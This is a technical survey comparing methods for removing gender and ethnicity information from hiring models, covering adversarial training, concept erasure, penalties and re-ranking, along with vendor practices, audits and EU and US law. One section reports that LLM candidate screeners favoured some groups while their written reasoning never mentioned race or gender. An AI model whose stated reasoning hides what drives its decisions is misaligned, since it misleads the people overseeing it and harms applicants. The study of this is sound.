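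The two results are compatible, since the test on new tweets concerned race in the sentiment model. But they weaken the evidence that the mention models had kept general information about gender or age. The people used to test a probe should not appear in the training data of either the encoder or the probe, and they should resemble the applicants the model will rank.

Some groups may be missing from the training data. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on photographs of people from only one racial group, then tested whether the classifiers' representations revealed race in a mixed population. Probes predicted race correctly 61–62% of the time, about as often as for a model trained on all the groups. An adversary could not have helped, because it could not learn to predict race from data in which everyone had the same race label. A company whose past applicants came almost entirely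 from one ethnic group would have a similar problem when it started recruiting more widely.

### Retraining the later layers

Removing an attribute from the last layer of an encoder can leave it in earlier layers. Song and Shmatikov trained a network to classify the gender of faces while an adversary removed information about identity from its last hidden layer. They then kept the early layers, replaced the later ones and trained the new network to recognise people. It was 5.6 to 7.4 percentage points more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same data, depending on the weight given to the adversary in the original training.

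Moving the adversary to the first layer prevented this gain but damaged the original task. Gender accuracy fell by 1.7 points with the lowest adversarial weight and by 45 points with the highest. Early layers detect general features of a face, such as edges and shapes, that many tasks need.

This matters if a vendor adapts one ranking model for several employers. Retraining the later layers on a new employer's scores could make the model use gender again, even if the original had passed every test. The vendor would need to keep the adversary in place during retraining and probe the retrained model again.

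### Is leakage harmless if the score ignores it?

A representation can contain gender information that has no effect on the score. Suppose it consists of two numbers, merit and gender, and the score head uses only merit. A probe would identify every candidate's gender, but changing the gender number would not change the score. Kumar and colleagues make this objection to the tweet experiments, arguing that recovering race from a model's representation does not prove that the model used it.

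The objection is strongest when the training scores are unbiased, as they were for FairCVdb's merit-trained model. But developers mainly use adversarial removal when the scores are biased, and training on biased scores rewards the score head for using any gender or ethnicity information the adversary missed.

Even modest leakage can allow harm. If the best possible probe is right 56% of the time in a balanced pool, Madras and colleagues' bound allows a selection ratio as low as 0.67 for a shortlist of 30% of applicants. A guaranteed ratio of at least 0.8 requires the best probe to be right no more than about 53% of the time. These are worst cases, and a real score head may use little of the remaining information.

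A balanced shortlist does not prove that the score ignores gender. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues trained image classifiers with a penalty for selecting two groups at different rates. They tested 72 combinations of task and protected attribute, such as judging attractiveness while equalising selection rates between men and women. In 71 of them, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to predict from the network's last layer. In the attractiveness task, a probe's accuracy at predicting gender reached 98%.

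The networks seem to have equalised selection by identifying each person's group and adjusting the score. To test this, Lohaus and colleagues trained another network with separate outputs for attractiveness and gender, and found a weighted sum of the two that closely reproduced the original classifier's decisions. They then replaced each person's gender output with a typical value for the other gender. For the most balanced classifiers, this changed about 30% of decisions, compared with roughly 7% when they retrained a classifier from different starting weights.

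Such an adjustment could be unlawful in the United States, even if an employer sees it as a fair correction. Title VII forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race or sex, and Lohaus and colleagues argue that a network that infers gender and adjusts the score to match may do this implicitly.

They did not test adversarial removal and do not expect their findings to apply to methods that clean the representation itself, though they leave open whether earlier layers might separate the groups. An adversary that sees only the score is closer to the penalty they studied, because it too lets the network keep gender information as long as the final scores are balanced. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* also found strong demographic leakage in X-ray models with small fairness gaps. A model with a small gap could be ignoring demographic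 information or using it to compensate.

Telling these apart requires a test of the score itself. Kumar and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy on cases that go against the usual pattern, such as highly rated women and low-rated men when men usually receive higher ratings. They compare the model with a clean one trained on a single group:

spuriousness score = |1 − model's accuracy on these cases / clean model's accuracy on them|.

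If the clean model is right 80% of the time and the tested model 60%, the result is 0.25. A result of zero suggests that the model does not depend on gender, but only if the ratings are unbiased. If the ratings penalize women, a model that reproduces the penalty exactly will correctly predict which women still received high ratings, so the result can be zero even though the model is biased. When the ratings are biased, a better test is to change only the signs of gender in an application and check whether the score changes, although it is difficult to change nothing else.

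Leakage also matters when the representation has uses beyond the original score head. A vendor might store applicants' representations, search them to fill other vacancies or train a new score head on them. The new head could use gender information that the old one did not, and anyone with access to the stored representations could infer the gender of applicants who never disclosed it.

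## Head-to-head comparisons with other ways of removing bias

Adversarial training often leaves some gender or ethnicity information behind, so a developer needs to know whether another method would remove more of it or reduce accuracy less. The alternatives change the training data, add a different penalty to the training objective, edit the representation after training, or adjust the shortlist.

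### Erasing a direction

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which edits a finished representation. The developer trains a linear classifier to predict gender, deletes the direction in the representation that the classifier relies on, and repeats the process with a new classifier. One round is often not enough because several directions can each carry part of the gender information.

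Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) works in a single step. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average representation. The method equalises these averages while changing the representations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − average x).

W rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Fitting the formula requires gender labels, but applying it to a new candidate does not.

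In the earlier worked example, past scores were t + 0.5g, where t is merit and g is +1 for men and −1 for women. Suppose a representation consists of that score and g.

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Original | t + 0.5g | g |
| After one round of INLP | t + 0.5g | 0 |
| After two rounds of INLP | 0 | 0 |
| After LEACE | t | 0 |

INLP's first classifier relies only on the second number, so the first round deletes it. The first number still reveals gender for 69% of candidates, so the second round deletes that as well, removing the information about merit too. LEACE subtracts only the part of the first number that gender explains. This is an extreme case, but *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result. A single projection based on group averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed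 the remaining information less.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers or new data, and it doesn't ensure a balanced shortlist. If women's scores had the same average as men's but twice the spread, as in the earlier example of a linear adversary, LEACE would change nothing. A shortlist of the top 30% would still include 36% of the women and 24% of the men, a selection ratio of 0.66.

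In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a further limit when the attribute correlates with the label the model predicts. An edit that keeps any linear information about the label cannot hide the attribute from linear classifiers in the whole population and among people with the same label at the same time. Their variant of LEACE, which equalises group averages separately within each label, recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE lost on chest X-rays. With biased hiring scores, though, it would share the weakness of a label-conditional adversary, because the label already contains the penalty.

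Fabris and colleagues describe an experiment in which Parasurama and Sedoc applied an older projection method to CVs, removing a gender direction from the embedding of each word. This did not reduce the amount of gender information in the CVs, perhaps because the combination of words still revealed it.

### Penalising dependence directly

A dependence penalty replaces the adversary with a formula. The most common choice in these comparisons is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for n candidates is

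HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH).

K contains the similarity between each pair of candidates' representations or scores, L contains the similarity between their genders, and H subtracts the averages. The result is high when candidates of the same gender have similar representations or scores.

The measure of similarity, called a kernel, determines what HSIC can detect. Suppose two men score −1 and +1, and two women score −2 and +2. If similarity is the product of two scores, HSIC is zero because the group averages are equal. If similarity is the product of the squared scores, HSIC is 2.25 because the women's scores are further from zero. Some kernels can detect any kind of dependence, given enough data. Training with HSIC avoids the instability of adversarial training.

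### Changing the data or the shortlist

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others, so that gender no longer correlates with the label. If past raters named 20 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women as top candidates, each top-rated man would get a weight of 0.75 and each top-rated woman a weight of 1.5, giving both groups a weighted total of 15 top candidates.

Reweighting takes little compute, but its effects depend on the model. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) cites earlier work in which reweighting made decision trees fairer but did not help a nearest-neighbour classifier. The paper adds that it is still hard to determine when reweighting will work on real data. Like repeating examples, reweighting cannot correct an unfairly low rating given to a strong female candidate.

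Re-ranking reorders the model's list without changing the model, for example by filling a set share of places from each group. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a related method for classifiers that applies a different threshold to each group.

In the worked example, re-ranking would correct the bias completely. The past scores rank candidates correctly within each gender, so taking the top 30% of each gender gives the same shortlist as ranking by merit. An adversary with λ = 10 reached a selection ratio of only 0.90. However, re-ranking requires each candidate's gender at the time of the decision, and in the United States it may conflict with Title VII's ban on different cut-offs for men and women. It would also select the wrong people if merit were distributed differently among male and female applicants.

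*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares adversarial training with adjusting a finished model's outputs on three datasets. Both methods brought the selection ratio close to 1, and their accuracies differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points compared with an ordinary model. A developer who cares only about the decisions may therefore gain little from training an adversary.

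### Results on tweets and biographies

*fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared adversaries with several other methods, using the same code on two text datasets. One task was to predict the sentiment of tweets while removing information about race, and the other was to predict people's occupations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies while removing information about gender.

In the table, a fairness score of 100 means equal recall between groups, and distance measures how far a model is from 100 on both accuracy and fairness. The figures are averages over five runs, except those for INLP, which come from a single run.

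| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: distance | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.3 | 61.2 | 47.7 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 23.2 |
| Balanced training data | 75.4 | 87.8 | 27.5 | 83.8 | 90.5 | 18.7 |
| One adversary | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 81.7 | 90.7 | 20.5 |
| Several diverse adversaries | 75.6 | 90.4 | 26.3 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 20.4 |
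| INLP | 73.3 | 85.6 | 30.3 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 21.0 |

Adversarial training did best on the tweets, but its lead over balancing the data was small. On the biographies, which are closer to hiring, balancing the data was about as fair and two points more accurate. Accuracy there typically varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so the two-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The ranking also depends on how much fairness a developer demands. At the strictest fairness levels on the tweets, the best method was a set of adversaries that also saw the target label. The adversaries and INLP did better in these tests than in the papers that introduced them, which Shen and colleagues attribute to more careful tuning.

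These results may overstate how well balancing would work for hiring, because occupation labels are less exposed to raters' bias than hiring scores. The comparison also measures recall gaps, not leakage, so it doesn't show which method left the least demographic information in the representation.

### Forty-five thousand runs

The largest comparison is *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), which covers 14 datasets, mostly census records, credit records and photographs of faces. Its 45,079 experiments tested two adversarial methods and several penalties. One of the penalties, HSIC, gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness overall, although it did less well on images.

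Adversarial training can be unstable, but it is not always. Of the two adversarial methods compared, the one that placed the adversary on the model's predictions gave scattered results, and raising λ did not reliably make the model fairer. The other, Madras and colleagues' method, places the adversary on the representation and had the most stable fairness during training of any method tested. Talukdar and colleagues also placed their adversary on the representation and found an orderly trade-off as they raised λ, although they measured fairness in the model's explanations.

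Fairness generally varied more between runs than accuracy did, even for ordinary models. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, the gap in selection rates between men and women was 7.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4.4 across ten runs. With so much variation, a method that doesn't reduce bias could appear to work in a single run.

Some of the worst results for adversarial removal come from *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), which compares methods on the Adult census dataset. The ± figures show variation between runs.

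| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates (points) | Gap in error rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 81.6% ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Penalty on the selection gap | 82.4% ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.0% ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |

Han and colleagues' ordinary models had 85.4% accuracy on the same dataset and a selection gap of 16.7 points. The two studies may have prepared the data differently, but the adversary here appears to have reduced accuracy without reducing the average gap. Yet the adversary in the output-adjustment study achieved almost equal selection rates on all three datasets. The Cauchy-Schwarz comparison comes from the paper that proposes the rival penalty, and its adversary may have been tuned less. The result probably depends heavily on the implementation.

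### Erasing nonlinear information

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, a method that applies HSIC to the finished representations of a language model. In each round, a new encoder makes the representation less dependent on the protected attribute while keeping it dependent on the task label and the original representation. A second step then rearranges the result so that the next encoder can preserve useful information more easily.

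Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with an adversarial method, INLP and three other erasure methods, over five runs. They tried several nonlinear probes on each representation and reported the most accurate. When the language model had been fine-tuned for the task, probe accuracy after the best competing method was still 12 to 14 percentage points above the majority-class guess on three text datasets. Obliviator reduced it to about the level of guessing.

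With representations from BERT, removing gender from the biographies noticeably reduced accuracy in predicting occupation. The loss was mild with representations from a larger DeepSeek model when Obliviator could use the occupation labels. Some of the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy therefore comes from how a particular model mixes information about gender and occupation.

These tests do not cover hiring scores that are themselves biased, where keeping information about the score would also keep some of the penalty. Obliviator can run without task labels, but skewed data are still a problem. Erasure reduced accuracy more when Akbari and colleagues made one dialect much more common among happy tweets and the other among sad ones.

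### A comparison under biased labels

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) compared methods on data with deliberately biased labels. Their networks outlined objects in images. In a set of face images, the researchers shrank the outlines for half the women in the training data but kept the original outlines for testing. For images of cells and skin lesions, they similarly gave some images in one group looser outlines.

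The table shows overlap with the reference outlines in percent, followed by the gap between groups in percentage points.

| Method | Faces | Cells | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1 / 5.5 | 91.2 / 4.4 | 81.7 / 19.6 |
| Adversary | 92.4 / 6.7 | 91.8 / 3.7 | 80.3 / 13.9 |
| Penalty for unequal outputs | 93.0 / 5.6 | 92.0 / 3.4 | 79.6 / 13.6 |
| Group conditioning | 96.8 / 0.5 | 91.8 / 3.6 | 85.8 / 6.7 |

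The adversary narrowed the gap for cells and skin lesions but widened it for faces. The paper does not report how much these figures vary between runs, so differences of about a point could be due to chance. The type of network may also have limited the adversary. Parikh and colleagues used a U-Net, which passes details from its early layers directly to its later ones, so an adversary attached to the deepest layer would miss some of the information that the output depends on.

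Group conditioning, the researchers' own method, adds group information instead of removing it. During training, the network receives each person's group as an input and learns how the labels differ between groups. When making predictions, it treats everyone as a member of the group with the more reliable labels. In the hiring example, a model would learn t + 0.5g and then score every candidate with g = +1. The resulting scores, t + 0.5, would rank candidates by merit, and the employer would not need to know a new candidate's gender.

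Parikh and colleagues did not test this method on hiring data, where it could fail if the model inferred gender from the biography and ignored the group input. The method also requires reliable labels for one group. Still, its large advantage on faces and skin lesions suggests that hiding the attribute is not always the best response to biased labels.

The experiment also shows how biased labels can mislead a developer who is choosing between methods. As the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the biased labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points. Recall gaps measured against biased hiring scores could mislead in the same way.

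### Editing a large language model as it reads a CV

Some employers ask a general-purpose language model whether to interview a candidate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such models on real information technology CVs, changing the names to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

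With simple prompts, the models' interview rates for Black and white candidates were nearly equal. Adding realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, produced differences of up to 12 percentage points. When the models were biased, they favoured Black candidates and women. Their written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

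Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models, meaning the numbers that pass between a network's layers. For race and gender separately, they averaged the activations for each of two groups on a set of synthetic prompts. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gave a direction u. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. As the model reads a CV, the edit changes each activation v to

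v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along u. If the group averages lie at 1 and 3, for example, the edit moves every activation to 2 along that direction. It applies at every layer and to every word or word fragment.

The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, such as Morehouse College's, even though the researchers had calculated the directions from other prompts. This is encouraging because an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan generalised poorly to new prompts.

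Editing the models lowered their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. MMLU does not measure skill at judging candidates, and the experiment did not test whether the edited models chose the best candidates. The experiment compared editing only with instructions not to discriminate, so it cannot show whether editing removes more bias than adversarial training.

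The edit's practical advantage is that it requires no retraining, only averages from example prompts. Adversarial training would require repeated updates to a network with billions of weights. A developer could also leave the language model unchanged and train a small adversarial layer on its output, as Peña and colleagues did with BERT. But that works only if a separate score head ranks the candidates, not if the language model makes the decision itself.

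Editing requires access to the activations, so customers who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it. It also lacks LEACE's guarantee, because removing the rescaled direction doesn't necessarily make the group averages equal. As with adversarial training, later fine-tuning on biased scores could undo the removal, so the developer would need to recalculate the edit and test it again.

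### Choosing a method

Adversarial training is most useful when a developer trains the encoder, the past scores are biased, and an input such as a biography contains information about both merit and gender. The benchmark results support placing the adversary on the representation and using several diverse adversaries where possible. A simpler method is a better choice for developers who don't have time to repeat training runs and train new probes.

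For structured CV fields, HSIC is a better first choice, since it had the best record on tabular data and is easier to control. Balancing the data makes more sense when the labels are reliable and some groups are rare in certain jobs. It also takes little enough effort to try alongside any other method.

LEACE suits embeddings that the developer cannot retrain, provided a linear model produces the scores and the developer checks the top of the ranking. If other people will use the embeddings in their own models, nonlinear erasure such as Obliviator offers stronger protection. Activation editing is the most practical option when an open language model makes the decision itself.

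Re-ranking gives the most direct control over who reaches the shortlist. It is the best choice if the law allows the employer to use gender or ethnicity this way and there is good reason to believe the groups are equally qualified.

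## What is known from hiring systems in use

HireVue, pymetrics and HiredScore, three sellers of hiring software, have each described how they reduce bias. None is documented as using a gradient-reversal adversary. Other vendors may use one privately. Outsiders know little about how vendors build these tools, as the research institute Brookings points out.

### HireVue stops scoring faces

HireVue sells recorded video interviews that software can score, and its models once analysed candidates' faces as well as their words. The privacy group EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that these tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). About a year later, in January 2021, HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* dates the change to March 2020.

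HireVue's stated reason for dropping visual analysis was that it correlated far less with job performance than other parts of the assessment did, and added little once the models had the candidate's words (Zuloaga, 2021). If so, deleting the video image was a better choice than cleaning it, as with the photographs in FairCVdb. By March 2022, HireVue said that its models ignored tone of voice too (HireVue, 2022).

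HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* describes the later system. Software transcribes each answer, and a language model based on RoBERTa turns the transcript into 768 numbers. A regression model then uses those numbers to predict how trained raters would score the answer. HireVue has a separate model for each of 19 competencies, such as adaptability, and reports an average correlation of 0.69 between the models' scores and the raters'.

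The raters watched video interviews, so a candidate's looks or accent may have influenced their ratings even though the model uses only a transcript. The model could reproduce some of that bias through wording that differs between groups. Transcription can also introduce errors. HireVue reports that its supplier gets 7–10% of words wrong across white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, compared with 15–30% for the alternatives it tested.

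### Deleting predictors is not adversarial training

HireVue's *AI Ethical Principles* describes a loop in which the company audits a model, removes features that may cause bias, retrains the model and tests it again. Five HireVue employees formalised this approach in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023). For each predictor, they divide its contribution to the score gap between groups by its influence on the predictions. They delete the predictors with the highest ratios, retrain the model and repeat.

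The table shows their worked illustration. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves.

| Predictors deleted | Correlation with the outcome | Average gap between groups (standard deviations) | Implied selection ratio, top 30% shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.343 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.552 | 0.313 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.529 | 0.237 | 0.76 |

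Deletion narrowed the gap by about a third with little loss of accuracy, but a shortlist of this length would still fail the four-fifths benchmark.

Rottman and colleagues got better results from a second method, multipenalty optimisation, which HireVue now uses. It trains the model to minimise

prediction error + α × size of the model's weights + β × group gap.

The second term discourages the model from fitting quirks of the training data. The group gap is the sum, over all groups, of the squared difference between a group's average score and the overall average. If men average 0.6 and women 0.4 in a pool with equal numbers of each, the group gap is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

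β plays a similar part to λ in adversarial training, but the penalty acts only on average scores. It doesn't remove gender from the 768 numbers, so a new model trained on them could use it again. The penalty also falls if the model moves every score closer to the overall average. Halving each candidate's distance from 0.5 would cut it from 0.02 to 0.005 without changing the ranking at all. The error term discourages this, and HireVue also tests models for adverse impact before using them, which would catch it.

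Workday's *Responsible AI at HiredScore* describes two other measures. HiredScore removes features that correlate with gender or race, and it balances the proportions of positive and negative training examples for each group.

These methods differ from adversarial training in what they change and in how the developer judges success.

| Method | What it changes | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The encoder | A new probe cannot predict the attribute |
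| HireVue's penalty | The weights that produce the score | Groups have similar average scores |
| Deleting predictors | The inputs | The score gap shrinks, or the model passes the four-fifths test |
| HiredScore's balancing | The training examples | Each group has a similar mix of good and bad examples |

### The pymetrics audit

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports the most detailed outside check of a vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played 12 short games, and the company's product compared their play with that of an employer's best staff. The training data typically included only 50 to 100 of those employees, along with a comparison group from pymetrics' database.

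To test for bias, pymetrics used a third set of more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their gender and ethnicity. It searched for a combination of game features that predicted well and passed the four-fifths test on this set, and it abandoned the model if it found none. The company used demographic labels to choose a model, but it did not train a network to remove gender and ethnicity information.

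A team from Northeastern University examined the source code and data in summer 2020. They asked whether the code applied the four-fifths test correctly, whether models used demographic data as inputs, whether a dishonest client could get round the test, whether staff could release a biased model, and whether the handling of missing data distorted the results.

The code did what pymetrics said it did, and the auditors could not get a biased model past the test with manipulated data. However, the software did not stop a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading a model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

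pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. To protect their independence, the auditors took the money before delivering any findings, published the contract and budget, and kept the right to report bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix them. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. The paper states that they contributed to its background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

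The audit's scope matters more than the payment. Pymetrics and the auditors agreed in advance that the audit would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. The auditors also did not assess whether the games predict job performance. The pass therefore showed that pymetrics did what it had promised, without establishing that the promise was a good one.

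pymetrics tested its models for bias at cut-offs that select the top 50% and the top 30% of candidates. The model that the auditors studied most closely passed down to the top 20%, so an employer that interviewed only the top 5% had no assurance that the model would pass at that cut-off. pymetrics also seems to have used the same volunteers to choose the features and to check the final model, which tends to make the result look better than it is. If 10,000 volunteers are split evenly among five ethnic groups, the margin of error on a ratio of selection rates near 0.8 is about ±0.08, so a search through many models could find one that passes partly by luck. pymetrics said that it retested models on real applicants after deployment, but the audit did not cover this.

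The auditors agreed not to challenge the choice to test models after training. They explained that correcting bias during training requires complete demographic data, and that employers may be unwilling to share such data about their staff. This overstates the obstacle, because HireVue's penalty skips people without labels, and Beutel and colleagues got useful results from an adversary with 500 labelled examples. A bigger problem is probably that an adversary would have very few top employees to learn from.

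### Getting the labels in Europe

Except in label-free designs such as the face adversary, adversarial removal requires gender or ethnicity labels during training, but not during ranking. Under European Union law, gender is ordinary personal data, but ethnicity belongs to the "special categories" that companies may process only under an exception.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened one such exception on July 27, 2026. Its new Article 4a lets companies process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception previously covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, which include recruitment tools, and now also covers employers that use them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that lawmakers rejected the European Commission's proposal for a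 looser test of simple necessity.

Article 4a sets six conditions. Companies must secure the data, restrict access to authorised staff and record why they needed it. The other conditions could cause difficulties for adversarial training:

- **No adequate substitute.** Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job. A regulator could ask why a developer needs ethnicity labels for training when the face adversary reduced leakage about as much without them. Labels would still be necessary to check that it had worked.
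- **No access for other parties.** Employers often hold the labels while vendors train the models. It is unclear how this condition applies to a vendor that processes data on an employer's behalf.
- **Deletion.** The company must delete the labels once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. But a model needs new probes each time the developer retrains it, so the developer may have to collect labels again.

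Article 4a also doesn't oblige applicants to state their ethnicity, so some labels will still be missing.

The AI Act's main duties for recruitment systems, including the duty to look for and correct bias in training data, apply from December 2, 2027. They cover a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities must make their existing systems comply by August 2, 2030. This gives private employers an incentive to leave an old, biased model alone, because rebuilding it with an adversary may bring it under the rules.

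### What the emotion ban means for video

Since February 2, 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as their face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban also covers recruitment. An employer in the EU therefore can't use a model that rates a candidate's enthusiasm or nervousness from facial expressions or tone of voice, even if gender and ethnicity have been removed from the model's representation.

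The ban on inferring emotions does not apply to a model that reads only a transcript, because text is not biometric data. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that takes a candidate's face as input and outputs an overall interview score without naming an emotion. Such a model may rely on smiles and frowns internally, and whether that counts as inferring emotions could depend on what the provider designed it to do. Even if the ban does not apply, the rules for high-risk recruitment systems will.

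### Is training with the attribute disparate treatment?

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice has unequal results. A developer who uses race or gender labels to reduce disparate impact may be accused of disparate treatment.

Rottman and colleagues argue that this accusation fails if the finished model doesn't receive the labels, since the same formula then applies to every candidate. For the same reason, they reject methods that adjust scores differently for each group. Adversarial training would meet their standard, because the developer discards the adversary before the model scores anyone. This is the view of a company that sells such models, though, and courts may not share it.

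The opposing argument is based on how the developer created the formula. The developer chose the weights partly because of their effect on racial groups, and without the race labels the shortlist would have included some different people.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training a model with an adversary before anyone applies looks more like designing a test, while discarding a shortlist and retraining the model because of who was on it looks more like throwing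 out the results.

The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the federal guidelines makes the employer's position more difficult. Correcting a model has often been justified as a way to avoid liability for disparate impact, but that justification is less persuasive to federal agencies that no longer accept the guidelines' reading of the law. An employer could still face a private lawsuit for not correcting a biased model. The question remained unsettled in late 2026.

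Adversarial removal may be easier to defend than a penalty on group gaps, because it is meant to stop the model from telling groups apart, whereas the penalty aims directly at more equal results. That defence depends on the removal working. If a probe can still identify race, an opponent could argue that the model infers each candidate's group and adjusts the score accordingly. Lohaus and colleagues make this argument about other methods.

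### What audits and laboratory studies can each show

An audit of a deployed system can find problems that do not exist in a laboratory. The pymetrics auditors found that the company relied on a checklist and a colleague to guard against untested models. They also noted that the volunteers in the test data might differ from the people who apply for a particular job, but they could not fully investigate this. HireVue commissioned its own audit from the firm ORCAA, whose staff interviewed job seekers and customers as well as data scientists. According to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), the audit raised the possibility that some groups are less comfortable being interviewed by software. This could affect who completes an application, which an experiment on a fixed set of CVs could not detect.

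How much can be learned from an audit, however, depends on its scope. ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but it examined only one ready-made assessment for early-career candidates. In *We're using AI more and more for hiring*, Engler (2021) looked at early audits of this kind and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing alone would not produce accountability.

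In laboratory studies, researchers can establish the effect of an adversary by training the same network with and without one. With synthetic CVs, they can also check both shortlists against true merit. An auditor usually sees only the model that the vendor chose to build and can't make either comparison.

An audit could measure leakage as well as a laboratory study can. The Northeastern team had game data and demographic labels for thousands of players, which is enough to train a probe. They found that between 19 and 30 of the 64 game features differed significantly between men and women, depending on the statistical test, so a probe would probably have predicted gender better than chance. They had no reason to train one, because pymetrics had promised equal pass rates and had never claimed that its models could not detect gender.
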